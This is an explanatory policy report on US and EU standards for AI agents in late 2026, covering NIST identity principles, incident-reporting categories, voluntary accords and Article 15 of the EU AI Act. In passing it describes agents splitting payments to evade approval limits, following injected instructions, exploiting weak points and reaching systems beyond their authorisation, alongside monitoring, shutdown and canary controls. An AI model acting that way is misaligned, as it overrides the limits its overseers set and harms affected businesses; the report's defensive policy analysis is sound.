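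As of December 2026, US standards for agents consist mostly of drafts, plans and voluntary advice. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme for agents that CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), launched in February. The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST promised that guidelines and other results would follow in the months after the launch.

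| NIST's work on agents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summary of responses on agent security | Published in May |
| Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Published in October, voluntary |
| Ten principles for agent identity | Published in October as a blog post, with a practical guide to follow |
| New edition of the attack taxonomy | Draft from November, open for comment |
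| Control overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to agents | In preparation |
| Incident response guide revised for AI | Planned |

Work on agent identity, for example, is at an early stage. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST posts on the subject in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with ten principles in October. Under these principles, each agent has an identity distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. A system that the agent can't alter records its actions, and people become involved when the stakes rise.

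Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains how several principles would work together against a confused deputy. The shop could issue the refund agent a credential valid for one order and ten minutes. When the agent requested a payment, the payment provider would check the credential and apply a fixed rule to the amount, whatever reason the agent gave. A hidden instruction could still cause a false refund on that order, but the agent would have no authority over any other order.

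NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme, told a conference that NIST normally starts such a project when "standards are in a much more mature place". The project's concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses. The larger group wants to adapt existing identity standards, while others want something new. Galluzzo also warned that requests for consent could exhaust people, and Yan's study of approvals makes this plausible.

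The choice of a standard also has economic effects. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several filers want NIST to build on their own approach to agent identity. If NIST chose one company's design, every other company would have to build products that work with it, and that company would have a lasting advantage. Waiting also has a drawback, because companies are meanwhile building identity systems that may not work with each other.

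### Reporting incidents

Existing rules for reporting incidents mostly assume an intruder. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the usual definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) introduced the category of control incident for cases in which nobody instructed the agent's action. The agencies also defined a near-miss as a case in which such an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't happen.

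Whether an event counts as a control incident depends on its cause, which an investigator may not learn until late in the investigation. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice. If it split a payment to avoid the approval limit, this could be a control incident. If it followed an instruction to pay again that an attacker had planted in a delivery note, that instruction is the primary cause and the event belongs with cyberattacks. If it paid again because the first confirmation got lost, the event may be neither. The shop loses the same amount in all three cases, and it needs somewhere to report the loss before it knows the cause.

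NIST's plans for its general guide to incident response could help with this. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, the agency is considering a guide in two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyberattacks that involve AI systems, and the other misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine what organisations should log, since investigators can't establish the cause of an incident without records of what the agent read and did.

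In their October practices, the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points, and to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored. Before restarting agents after an incident, developers should check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies also suggest placing canaries, harmless decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

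Most of this is established security practice, and the intrusions of July 2026 suggest that leading developers hadn't applied all of it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Companies that only deploy such agents may also use it, but it contains little about everyday commercial uses, such as handling a shop's refunds.

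Reporting remains largely voluntary. Developers must still follow existing laws on reporting cyberattacks, but the agencies only ask them to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency. Near-miss reports would be especially useful because near-misses are probably far more common than serious incidents, so trends would show up sooner. However, the agencies left a common severity score to future work. Until one exists, it will be hard to tell whether a developer that reports 20 incidents has worse controls than one that reports two or is just more open.

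Parnes objects that the practices neglect the victims of such incidents. The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to create channels for outsiders to report problems. But a developer can't warn a victim about an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found its agents' activity six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. In such cases the victim has to detect the attack alone, and may not know that a test at an AI company caused it.

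### Voluntary promises and binding law

In September 2026 six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

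The promise addresses the right problem, but its value depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine and publish. An auditor under the same limits METR and Redwood had at OpenAI could confirm that an incident happened without learning whether it was likely to happen again.

A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, will coordinate federal work on AI. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that its head, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself on safety and security. An industry organisation could write standards faster than a legislature and would have access to people who understand the systems, but its members would share an interest in standards they already meet.

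Voluntary standards can still gain legal and commercial force. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits. Government buyers and insurers may also require it. If the refund agent leaked a customer's address, a lawyer could ask why the shop hadn't followed the standard. This argument works only if the standard is specific enough for the lawyer to show that the shop ignored it, which is difficult with general principles.

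Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Laws rarely name attacks from the research literature so exactly.

The list reflects adversarial machine learning as it stood before agents were common. It omits prompt injection, though an injection arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err. The article's robustness requirement also covers errors and faults that no attacker caused, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems, so it could apply to some failures of uncompromised agents. However, it gives developers little guidance on what permissions or monitoring would be enough.

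Article 15 also covers only high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so an agent that refunds kettles would normally fall outside it. An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, even a hiring agent in Europe can operate without meeting Article 15.
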